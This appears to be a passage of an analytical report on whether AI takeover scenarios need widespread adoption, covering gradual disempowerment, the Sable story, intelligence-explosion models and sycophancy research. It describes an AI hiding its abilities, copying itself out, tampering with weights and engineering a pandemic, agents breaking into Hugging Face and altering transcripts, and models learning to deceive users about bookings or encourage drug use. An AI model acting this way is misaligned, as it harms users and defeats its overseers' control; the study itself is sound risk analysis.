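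The result might be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but direct a falling share of what the economy does. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains they depend on. The relative case would be much easier to miss because it would look like prosperity for a long time.

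Human influence might also decline before AI replaces many workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win business even though their output reflects human values less well, important work could reflect those values less and less while a person still nominally does it. The Census finding that two-thirds of AI-using firms used it solely to augment tasks therefore doesn't show that workers' judgement still shapes the work, even though augmentation keeps them employed.

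### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an online post, is the most detailed reply to the paper. It argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. People may stop earning wages, but by default they will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever remains. Owners can also use AI to invest for them. This points to severe inequality among humans, which the post treats as a serious risk but distinct from humanity as a whole losing control.

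The same reasoning applies to governments. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour may neglect them, but it is harder to see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too. If they had truthful AI advisers, they could see the problem coming, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. The post puts scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment at about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe due to misalignment. Critch was much more pessimistic in a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction at 50%, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. That timing would require very rapid automation of the economy.

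Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well. He accepts that it can't happen if the word means something as strong as carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection. After this clarification, the critic still disagreed, and remained much less worried about gradual disempowerment under the weaker definition than about AI that seeks power.

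Kulveit also argued that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it, and that people can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through civil war and the threat of revolution, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a quiet decline. The example supports Kulveit's point about formal authority, but it is poor evidence that people at the top would lose their power without a fight.

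One of his co-authors added that leaders might knowingly make a bad bargain, accepting a century of wealth and power and letting their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. The critic replied that this still involves misalignment, since the leader could have handed control to an AI that represented his interests. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version that its author finds coherent. In this version, people use AI that doesn't seek power but pursues its own preferences when it can. Because the AI gives each user an advantage over other people, they develop ideologies that excuse its behavior.

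The argument about capital therefore depends partly on whether AI systems will own assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a form of corporation for AI agents and considers the objection that it would hasten gradual disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. It also observes that human owners won't naturally let an AI spend a company's assets on the AI's own aims. Competition alone doesn't obviously change that, because an owner can let AI make money without supervision and still keep the money.

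### What economists add

*Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but finds it far from convincing. The post questions whether humans were ever in control. It also objects that the paper has no model of why AI systems would collude against people, when Chinese and American systems seem unlikely to cooperate much. It argues that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies rarely unite against anyone who isn't a criminal.

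It is fair to ask for a model, but collusion is the wrong thing to model. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their scenario requires no coordinated power-seeking, and it arguably happens because companies and states fail to coordinate. The lone individual is also safe today in a world that needs people like him to work, a condition they expect to disappear. Marginal Revolution is more convincing when it expects cheap copies of AI models to keep ownership fairly decentralised.

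*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models part of this process, in which firms automate too much even though they understand the danger. A firm that replaces a worker saves her whole wage, but other firms bear most of the loss when she spends less. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate beyond the point that is best for everyone, including firm owners. In the model, more competition and better AI increase the excess, and only a tax on automation removes it. Universal basic income and retraining do not.

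This supports the claim that competition can push firms into an outcome none of them wants. It doesn't show that humans lose control, since the owners end up poorer than they could have been but are still owners. The danger that Falk and Tsoukalas describe begins when AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, and slow adoption would make that less likely.

Other work gives reasons to think that abrupt change could follow a slow start. In the theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the effect of better AI depends on how firms combine people and machines. If people and AI work in the same firms, the human share can fall continuously as AI improves. But if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human firms at once. In the second case, a survey of established firms might show little AI use until shortly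 before many of them closed. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation in which wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages early on wouldn't rule out a later fall either.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a 2025 estimate by Barnett of roughly a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. The reasoning is that developers can add AI workers faster than anyone can build factories and infrastructure, so each extra worker contributes less. If wages did fall that low, whether people starved would depend on what they owned and what governments gave them.

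### The links that fail when adoption is low

Most of these scenarios give similar results on the five-link test. The goal link holds without widespread adoption, as it did in the freight story, and the incentives that worry Kulveit and colleagues already exist in companies and states. Concealment is harder without that adoption. The factory in Christiano's story could fool its first auditors, but in a world with little AI, many engineers would still run ordinary factories and could work out what was wrong with this one. Gradual disempowerment needs less concealment, since much of it could happen in plain view.

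Without widespread deployment, AI clearly would not take away people's economic power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a sequence in which capability leads to widespread use, which displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Without widespread use, the sequence stops after its first step. As a rough calculation, if AI took over a tenth of paid work in the United States and all of those wages went to owners of capital, with GDP unchanged, labour's share of income would fall from about 60% to 54%. Workers would certainly notice the loss, but the economy would still depend on them.

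Resistance is more effective when adoption is low because people still staff the offices, factories and armies, so they can strike or refuse orders. Refusing to use AI is also less of a disadvantage when few rivals use it. For example, a country that bans automated management loses little if its neighbours hardly use it either. But each new adopter increases the disadvantage for those who still refuse, so low adoption may not last.

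Dependence on AI is not enough to make a loss of control irreversible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. A society that still has human managers, accountants and engineers has such means. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued more broadly that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed, and added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of the people they needed. People's continued indispensability is probably the strongest argument that slow adoption keeps this kind of risk manageable.

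In the notation of the previous section, *C\*(A)* therefore has no finite value when *A* is low, so the Production Web, gradual disempowerment and both of Christiano's stories are adoption-dependent. Nobody knows the minimum *A* they require. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question.

### Would a few critical institutions be enough?

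Gradual loss of control might not require much deployment if the right institutions adopted AI. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its security forces, and write and apply its laws. A government could automate the security forces while most private firms barely used AI. It would then have much less to fear from soldiers refusing orders, and also from mass protests, since AI surveillance might let it stop unrest before it grew.

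Governments would find it harder to stop depending on the public for taxes. As long as people do most of the work, the government needs the taxes they pay, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and productive even if it no longer fears them. A small country might be an exception if it hosted data centres, sold AI services abroad and lived on the proceeds, much as some rentier states live on oil. Its own citizens might hardly use AI, but its foreign customers would have to use a lot of it, so the scenario still needs wide adoption somewhere.

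If a few institutions are automated, such as a police force or an army, and their AI obeys orders, power passes to whoever gives the orders. The result could be a very durable dictatorship, but it wouldn't be an AI takeover, because humans would still make the most consequential decisions. Everyone would lose control by this route only if the AI acted on goals its commanders didn't intend, or if the institution stopped answering to the people who nominally run it. Kulveit thinks the second is realistic, arguing that the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. This is more plausible for a whole government that depends on AI for its advice, laws and revenue than for one automated police force whose minister still has human colleagues to consult.

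## Takeover by one highly capable system

In an older scenario, which Clarke and Martin call "brain in a box", a single AI system becomes far more capable than humanity, hides this for as long as it needs to, and then takes control, perhaps without ever having had a customer. Unlike in a gradual loss of control, people do not hand power to the system. This is the clearest example of a capability-triggered scenario.

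### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I.J. Good published the central idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The process he described does not require the machine or its successors to have any users.

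Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". His *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) describes one way a computer program might come to affect the physical world. A hypothetical AI learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and gets someone to mix the products by paying or tricking them. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that can build better ones. The AI would need an internet connection, some money and one person's help.

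In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided such a takeover into phases. The AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Until then it cooperates, because its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved while still weak. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a fictional account of how a takeover might happen. Like the earlier versions, their scenario can happen without widespread deployment only if the AI gains capability quickly, conceals its intentions until it is too late to resist, and turns intelligence into physical power from a small starting position.

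### What Sable needs from the outside world

In the book, a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model called Sable and sets it to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a later retelling, quotes this passage.

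Sable then copies itself to computers that Galvanic doesn't control, and acquires money and human helpers. Galvanic is also making a smaller model from Sable, and Sable breaks into the company and replaces that model's weights with ones it has chosen. Later it causes a pandemic, and people put more AI and robots to work to cope with the damage. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people.

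| Step | Contact with the outside world | Does it need wide use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its ability | None, beyond Galvanic's staff and computers | No |
| Copies itself out | A network connection, and computers to rent or break into | No |
| Gains money and helpers | Online payments, and people who will work for a stranger | No, though an AI agent would be less conspicuous if there were many others |
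| Alters the smaller model | Access to Galvanic's network | Not for the break-in, but the smaller model gives Sable little influence unless people use it |
| Causes a pandemic | A laboratory, and people or machines to do the work | No |
| Gains robots and factories during the recovery | Governments and firms that turn to AI in an emergency | Yes, but the emergency itself causes the adoption |
| Becomes superintelligent | Computers and electricity, then raw materials | No |

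The recovery is the only step that needs wide adoption of AI, and adoption could be close to zero when the pandemic begins. A survey taken the year before would be little help in predicting how much people would rely on AI once many of them were ill.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their argument depends on the middle of the story. In an online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the start of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. This shorter version depends much less on the outside world and more on Good's claim that machines can rapidly improve themselves, because Sable would have to become superintelligent before it had any money, helpers or laboratories.

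### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Good's explosion doesn't follow automatically from a machine that can design better machines. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might be held up by something the machine can't supply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Their condition has three parts:

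*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

Here *r*, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% of growth in research effort. *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. *k* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. From past data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1 and *k* is about 6.5, so the condition holds if *u* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

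Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *u* has recently been about 9%. When Anthropic brought out Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Its later model Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect *u* to rise, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress.

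In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI was doing all the research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

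The two papers differ more on *r* than on the present. With *r* at 1.2 to 1.9 in the formula above, the threshold for *u* falls from 15% to between 8% and 13%, which puts the 9% estimate near the lower end of that range. This comparison is rough, because the estimates of *r* come from different data and the 9% is probably too high. But it shows that nobody should be very confident about how far away the threshold is.

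Computing power might be the most serious obstacle. If the experiments researchers use to test new ideas have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on this as mixed. Time might be another obstacle, since a training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition, and a takeover doesn't require infinite growth.

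Very little of this depends on customers. AI companies use their own systems for research, and Chan and colleagues note that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Some models include the wider economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that AI automates all software research but only 5% of work in other sectors. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years.

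Faster AI research also would not necessarily produce a system capable of takeover. Cunningham and colleagues think the near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, confined to tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. A system could become very good at making algorithms efficient and remain mediocre at deceiving people or running a biology laboratory. Progress on narrow tasks might spill over to these other abilities, for example if a narrow system invented a much better way to learn from few examples. Without such a spillover, an intelligence explosion could produce a system that is exceptional at AI research but still couldn't do what Sable does.

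### Staying hidden from the developer

Because Sable has no customers, it mainly has to fool Galvanic's staff, who can read its records and run tests on it. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the moment when the company carries on despite warning signs as, in a sense, the point of no return. So Sable doesn't hide perfectly, and the story also requires a developer that ignores the warning signs it sees.

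Real AI systems have tried to hide what they were doing, but not very successfully. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People found out, but only after the break-in. A more capable system might hide its actions better, but its developer would be studying failures like this one.

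### Does intelligence produce power?

Turning intelligence into physical power has drawn the most criticism of the three requirements. The economist Robin Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky in 2008, arguing that progress mostly comes from many small improvements, which firms make separately and then sell to one another or copy. A project that cut itself off from that exchange would have to out-invent the rest of the world. He therefore expected AI to improve across the whole economy, without one isolated machine getting far ahead.

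Yudkowsky replied that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans dominate the planet. A few general improvements in thinking can apparently matter more than many specialised ones. Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people share and accumulate what they learn. If he is right, the example is weaker evidence of what one isolated mind could do. But a modern AI isn't isolated in that way, because it has learned from much of what humans have written. Hanson's argument is stronger against the claim that one AI project could gain a huge lead over its rivals, for the same reason that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how far ahead a project could get if most of its ideas came from public research.

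The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers could automate AI research, and eventually almost everything else, with many separate services that each do a limited task. None of them would need long-term goals of its own. People could also use these services to defend themselves if somebody built a dangerous agent.

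The usual reply is that customers and developers want agents that can pursue a goal for a long time without help, so companies will build them even if they don't have to. AI companies already give research tasks to teams of agents. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that dividing up the work isn't enough, since those agents cooperated despite having separate tasks. Drexler's point about defence still stands, but it depends on widespread adoption. Without that, few people outside the developer would have AI services to defend themselves with.

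In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They note that modern humans can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors couldn't, though the two hardly differ biologically. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and they see AI as one more tool that people can use. They therefore doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, except in the few tasks where speed is decisive.

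"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, that could prove the paper's view wrong. By the paper's standard, an AI that was very good at raising money for charity wouldn't refute the second prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

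AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which companies, government and the military adopt AI quickly. The group accepts that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason why humans should already be at that limit. The best forecasting has improved since political scientists first measured it carefully in the 1980s. On persuasion, the group notes that the most persuasive person in a village is rarely the most persuasive in the world. It also rejects the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare. Size is vague too, since a snake can be longer than a person but weigh less, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both.

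This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't surpass humans, but it doesn't show that surpassing them is enough for a takeover. An AI that forecast elections slightly better than the best human teams would have an advantage in betting markets, but that wouldn't give it control of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the same essay that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, which nobody can speed up at will. AI Futures Project answers that a better learner needs less data, as teenagers do when they learn to drive in a few months. That would reduce the number of experiments needed, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster or shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

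Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI spreads slowly is also in some tension with their belief that people assisted by AI can keep up with it. If adoption is close to zero, most of the people who would have to resist a rogue system have no comparable AI to help them. The developer does, but its best AI may be the rogue one. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that capability won't jump so far ahead, and that ordinary safeguards, such as giving each system only the access it needs, will work. Their case then depends on capability not jumping rapidly, and the evidence on AI research leaves open whether it will.

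Tools matter, but an AI wouldn't necessarily have to make its own. If Good's machine had existed in 1965 and been as intelligent as Sable, it couldn't have rented a server in another country, received money through an online account or ordered DNA by email. There were few other computers it could have copied itself to, and probably none that could have run it. It would have had to work through the handful of people who operated it, and they could have unplugged it. Sable has far better prospects because people have since connected laboratories, banks and computers to the internet, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

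### What remains when hardly anyone uses AI

The steps involving the system's goals and concealment don't require any adoption, just as they didn't in Kokotajlo's soft takeoff. Slow adoption could even make takeover slightly easier, because few defenders would have AI of their own and resistance might be weaker.

A highly capable system could still gain power without widespread deployment, but only because the world is already digitised. It could use rented servers, online payments and laboratories that accept orders from strangers, all of which exist whether or not ordinary firms use AI.

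Making the takeover permanent is harder. An AI that killed or disabled most people would soon need something else to run power stations and replace broken chips. It could take over existing robots if they were common. Otherwise, it would have to keep many people working while it built its own, and those people might discover what was happening and stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by making Sable intelligent enough to invent new technology. A less capable AI would depend on robots that people had already installed, so the scenario is fully capability-triggered only if the AI is extremely capable, and is otherwise adoption-assisted.

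## Misaligned behaviour that arises in use

A developer can train a bad goal into a model it never sells, so a misalignment scenario can begin without customers. But some companies also train their models on customers' ratings, and that training could produce a bad goal. A model could also start with acceptable goals and pick up a bad one while it is running. If either process needs many users, slow adoption would reduce the chance of a bad goal as well as the chance of the later steps in a scenario.

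### Why ratings reward what pleases

The best-studied fault of this kind is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Ordinary training can produce it. People rate the chatbot's answers by choosing the better of two or by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

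People usually rate an answer soon after reading it. If a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother, "yes, you were protecting yourself" feels good immediately. The harm from bad advice may come months later, when he is no longer asked to rate the answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted those models more (Mountain View Voice, 2026), so a company that looked only at the ratings would have preferred the model that gave worse advice. Participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic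 models equally objective (Stanford University, 2026).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It does so when the model's sycophantic answers tend to be among those the reward model scores highly. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects it. If the model agreed in a share *p* of its answers before training, the share afterwards is:

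*p* × e^(*βd*) / (*p* × e^(*βd*) + 1 − *p*)

*β* measures how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose *p* is 30% and *d* is 1. The model ends up agreeing 54% of the time with *β* at 1, and 76% with *β* at 2. If raters prefer corrections by the same margin, so that *d* is −1, training with *β* at 1 reduces the share to 14%. Training amplifies a bias in the ratings, whether it favours agreement or correction.

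The number of users doesn't appear in this formula. It can matter only indirectly, for example by letting the developer measure *d* more accurately or by changing who gives the ratings.

### Learning whom to mislead

Flattery is a mild fault, but the same training can produce worse ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. There were four settings:

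- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- Booking: the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did so had a good experience at first. The model learned to leave out the risks.
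- Politics: users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also found it in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug abuse, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only some users rewarding such encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from background details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

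Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather, a tactic the screening model was less likely to catch.

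The experiment used simulated users, whose feedback Williams and colleagues describe as realistic only for certain minorities of real users. It is therefore weak evidence about how often real ratings would have this effect, but it does show that a model can learn to deceive users before it is deployed.

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it may have information about a real customer's worries, opinions and habits.

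### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

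The tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. Because OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, a fault that users liked could get through both stages.

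OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too sycophantic, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version. This is the best-documented case in which customers' ratings probably made a widely used model behave worse. It doesn't show that this required hundreds of millions of customers.

### How much of the fault comes from ratings?

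Models can be sycophantic before anyone rates their answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on people's preferences. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

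Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models and found that the training stage at which sycophancy appears depends on the behaviour. Even the versions trained only to predict text deferred to a wrong claim in the question, and deferred more if the claim came from a professor. Those versions mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, but every version with later training gave way more often.

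The two papers seem to conflict, because the earliest versions that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers more often than the later ones did. The wording of the objections may explain some of the difference. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", while Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications and citations. A bare objection gives the model no new reason to change its answer, so it is probably the cleaner test of sycophancy.

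Ratings also vary in how much they favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three sets of human preferences. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, however, people voting on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the third set, drawn from five countries for a project on diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

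Developers can also reduce sycophancy without new ratings. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight current models in longer conversations, found that a standing instruction to be factual made all eight less sycophantic. But seven also became more likely to withhold reassurance the user deserved.

These results limit the claim that users make models sycophantic. Much of the behaviour comes from text and examples that the developer chose, so it would exist in a model with no users. However, Yang and colleagues tested open models trained on fixed, published datasets, so their results may not apply to a model that a company keeps retraining on its customers' reactions.

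### Does the pressure grow with the number of users?

A product with more users usually collects more feedback and serves a wider variety of people, and it may earn more from keeping them engaged. Each of these could affect the model, but they don't always increase together.

More feedback lets a developer detect smaller differences. Suppose it compares two versions of a chatbot, each with an approval rate of about 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of size *δ*, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of ratings it needs for each version is approximately:

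*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *δ*² ≈ 3.9 / *δ*²

Detecting a five-point advantage (*δ* = 0.05) takes about 1,600 ratings per version, and detecting a 0.1-point advantage takes about 3.9 million. The table shows how long it would take to collect them if 1% of users left one rating a week (an invented figure) and the company split the ratings evenly between the versions.

| Advantage in approval | Ratings per version | With 10,000 weekly users | With 1.2 billion weekly users |
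|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 7 months | 3 minutes |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 15 years | 1 hour |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 1,500 years | 5 days |

Training doesn't test each habit for statistical significance, so the calculation is only a guide to what can be learned from the ratings. But it shows why the number of users matters. Ratings from ten thousand users could teach a chatbot obvious flattery, while ratings from a billion could also teach it a turn of phrase that makes one extra person in a thousand click thumbs-up. Testers would probably not notice that phrase, and a model could learn thousands like it.

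Scale doesn't create the bias. If people slightly prefer being corrected, more ratings will reveal that too. A developer can also detect the larger biases without scale. A few thousand comparisons would be enough to find the gaps of 8.6 and 10.6 points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, and a company can pay for that many before it has any customers.

The variety of users matters because of the minority that Williams and colleagues describe. A chatbot for the general public will have some users who reward it for encouraging a drug habit, while one used only by tax accountants may have none. If 2% of 1.2 billion users were vulnerable in a similar way, that would be 24 million people. But the product doesn't have to be that big, because a companion app aimed at lonely people could have few users and a much higher share of vulnerable ones.

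Information about each user may affect sycophancy more than the number of users does. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This effect would occur even with a single user. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

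A company that relies on engagement for revenue has more reason to optimise hard for user approval, which raises *β* in the formula above. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is free and that optimising for it can increase use of the product. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests that a company's business model matters as well as its size, though it doesn't prove that the training caused the harm. A firm with 50,000 subscribers who pay for companionship has more reason to train for approval than a much larger one whose customers pay for working code.

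Competition for approval can have similar effects even with a tiny audience. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the models were then trained on the winning ones. In one of the models, posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, even though both models were instructed to stay truthful.

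The percentages sound worse than the absolute rates. That 188.6% increase was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and a 14% rise in misleading sales pitches was from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the other model, disinformation on social media fell. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people chose one trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms the pitches became more persuasive, but not that people reward deception in particular, and El and Zou suggest real audiences might penalise invented facts.

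More users also report more faults, which works in the opposite direction. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within two days of the full rollout, after its own tests had missed it. But this protects least against the faults that approval training tends to produce. People who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain, and if a model misleads only 2% of its users, the other 98% have nothing to report. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who did notice the flattery, stopped confiding in a chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating its conversation, the remaining ratings will come disproportionately from people who like being flattered.

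In the five-link test, user feedback at most makes the goal link adoption-assisted. The developer can produce the same kind of fault with paid raters, simulated users or badly chosen examples, so slow adoption doesn't remove it. Slow adoption would mainly make it harder for training to find manipulation that is very subtle or that works on unusual people. A takeover scenario that starts with a sycophantic chatbot also still needs an account of how the chatbot gains power.

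### Aims that spread between running copies

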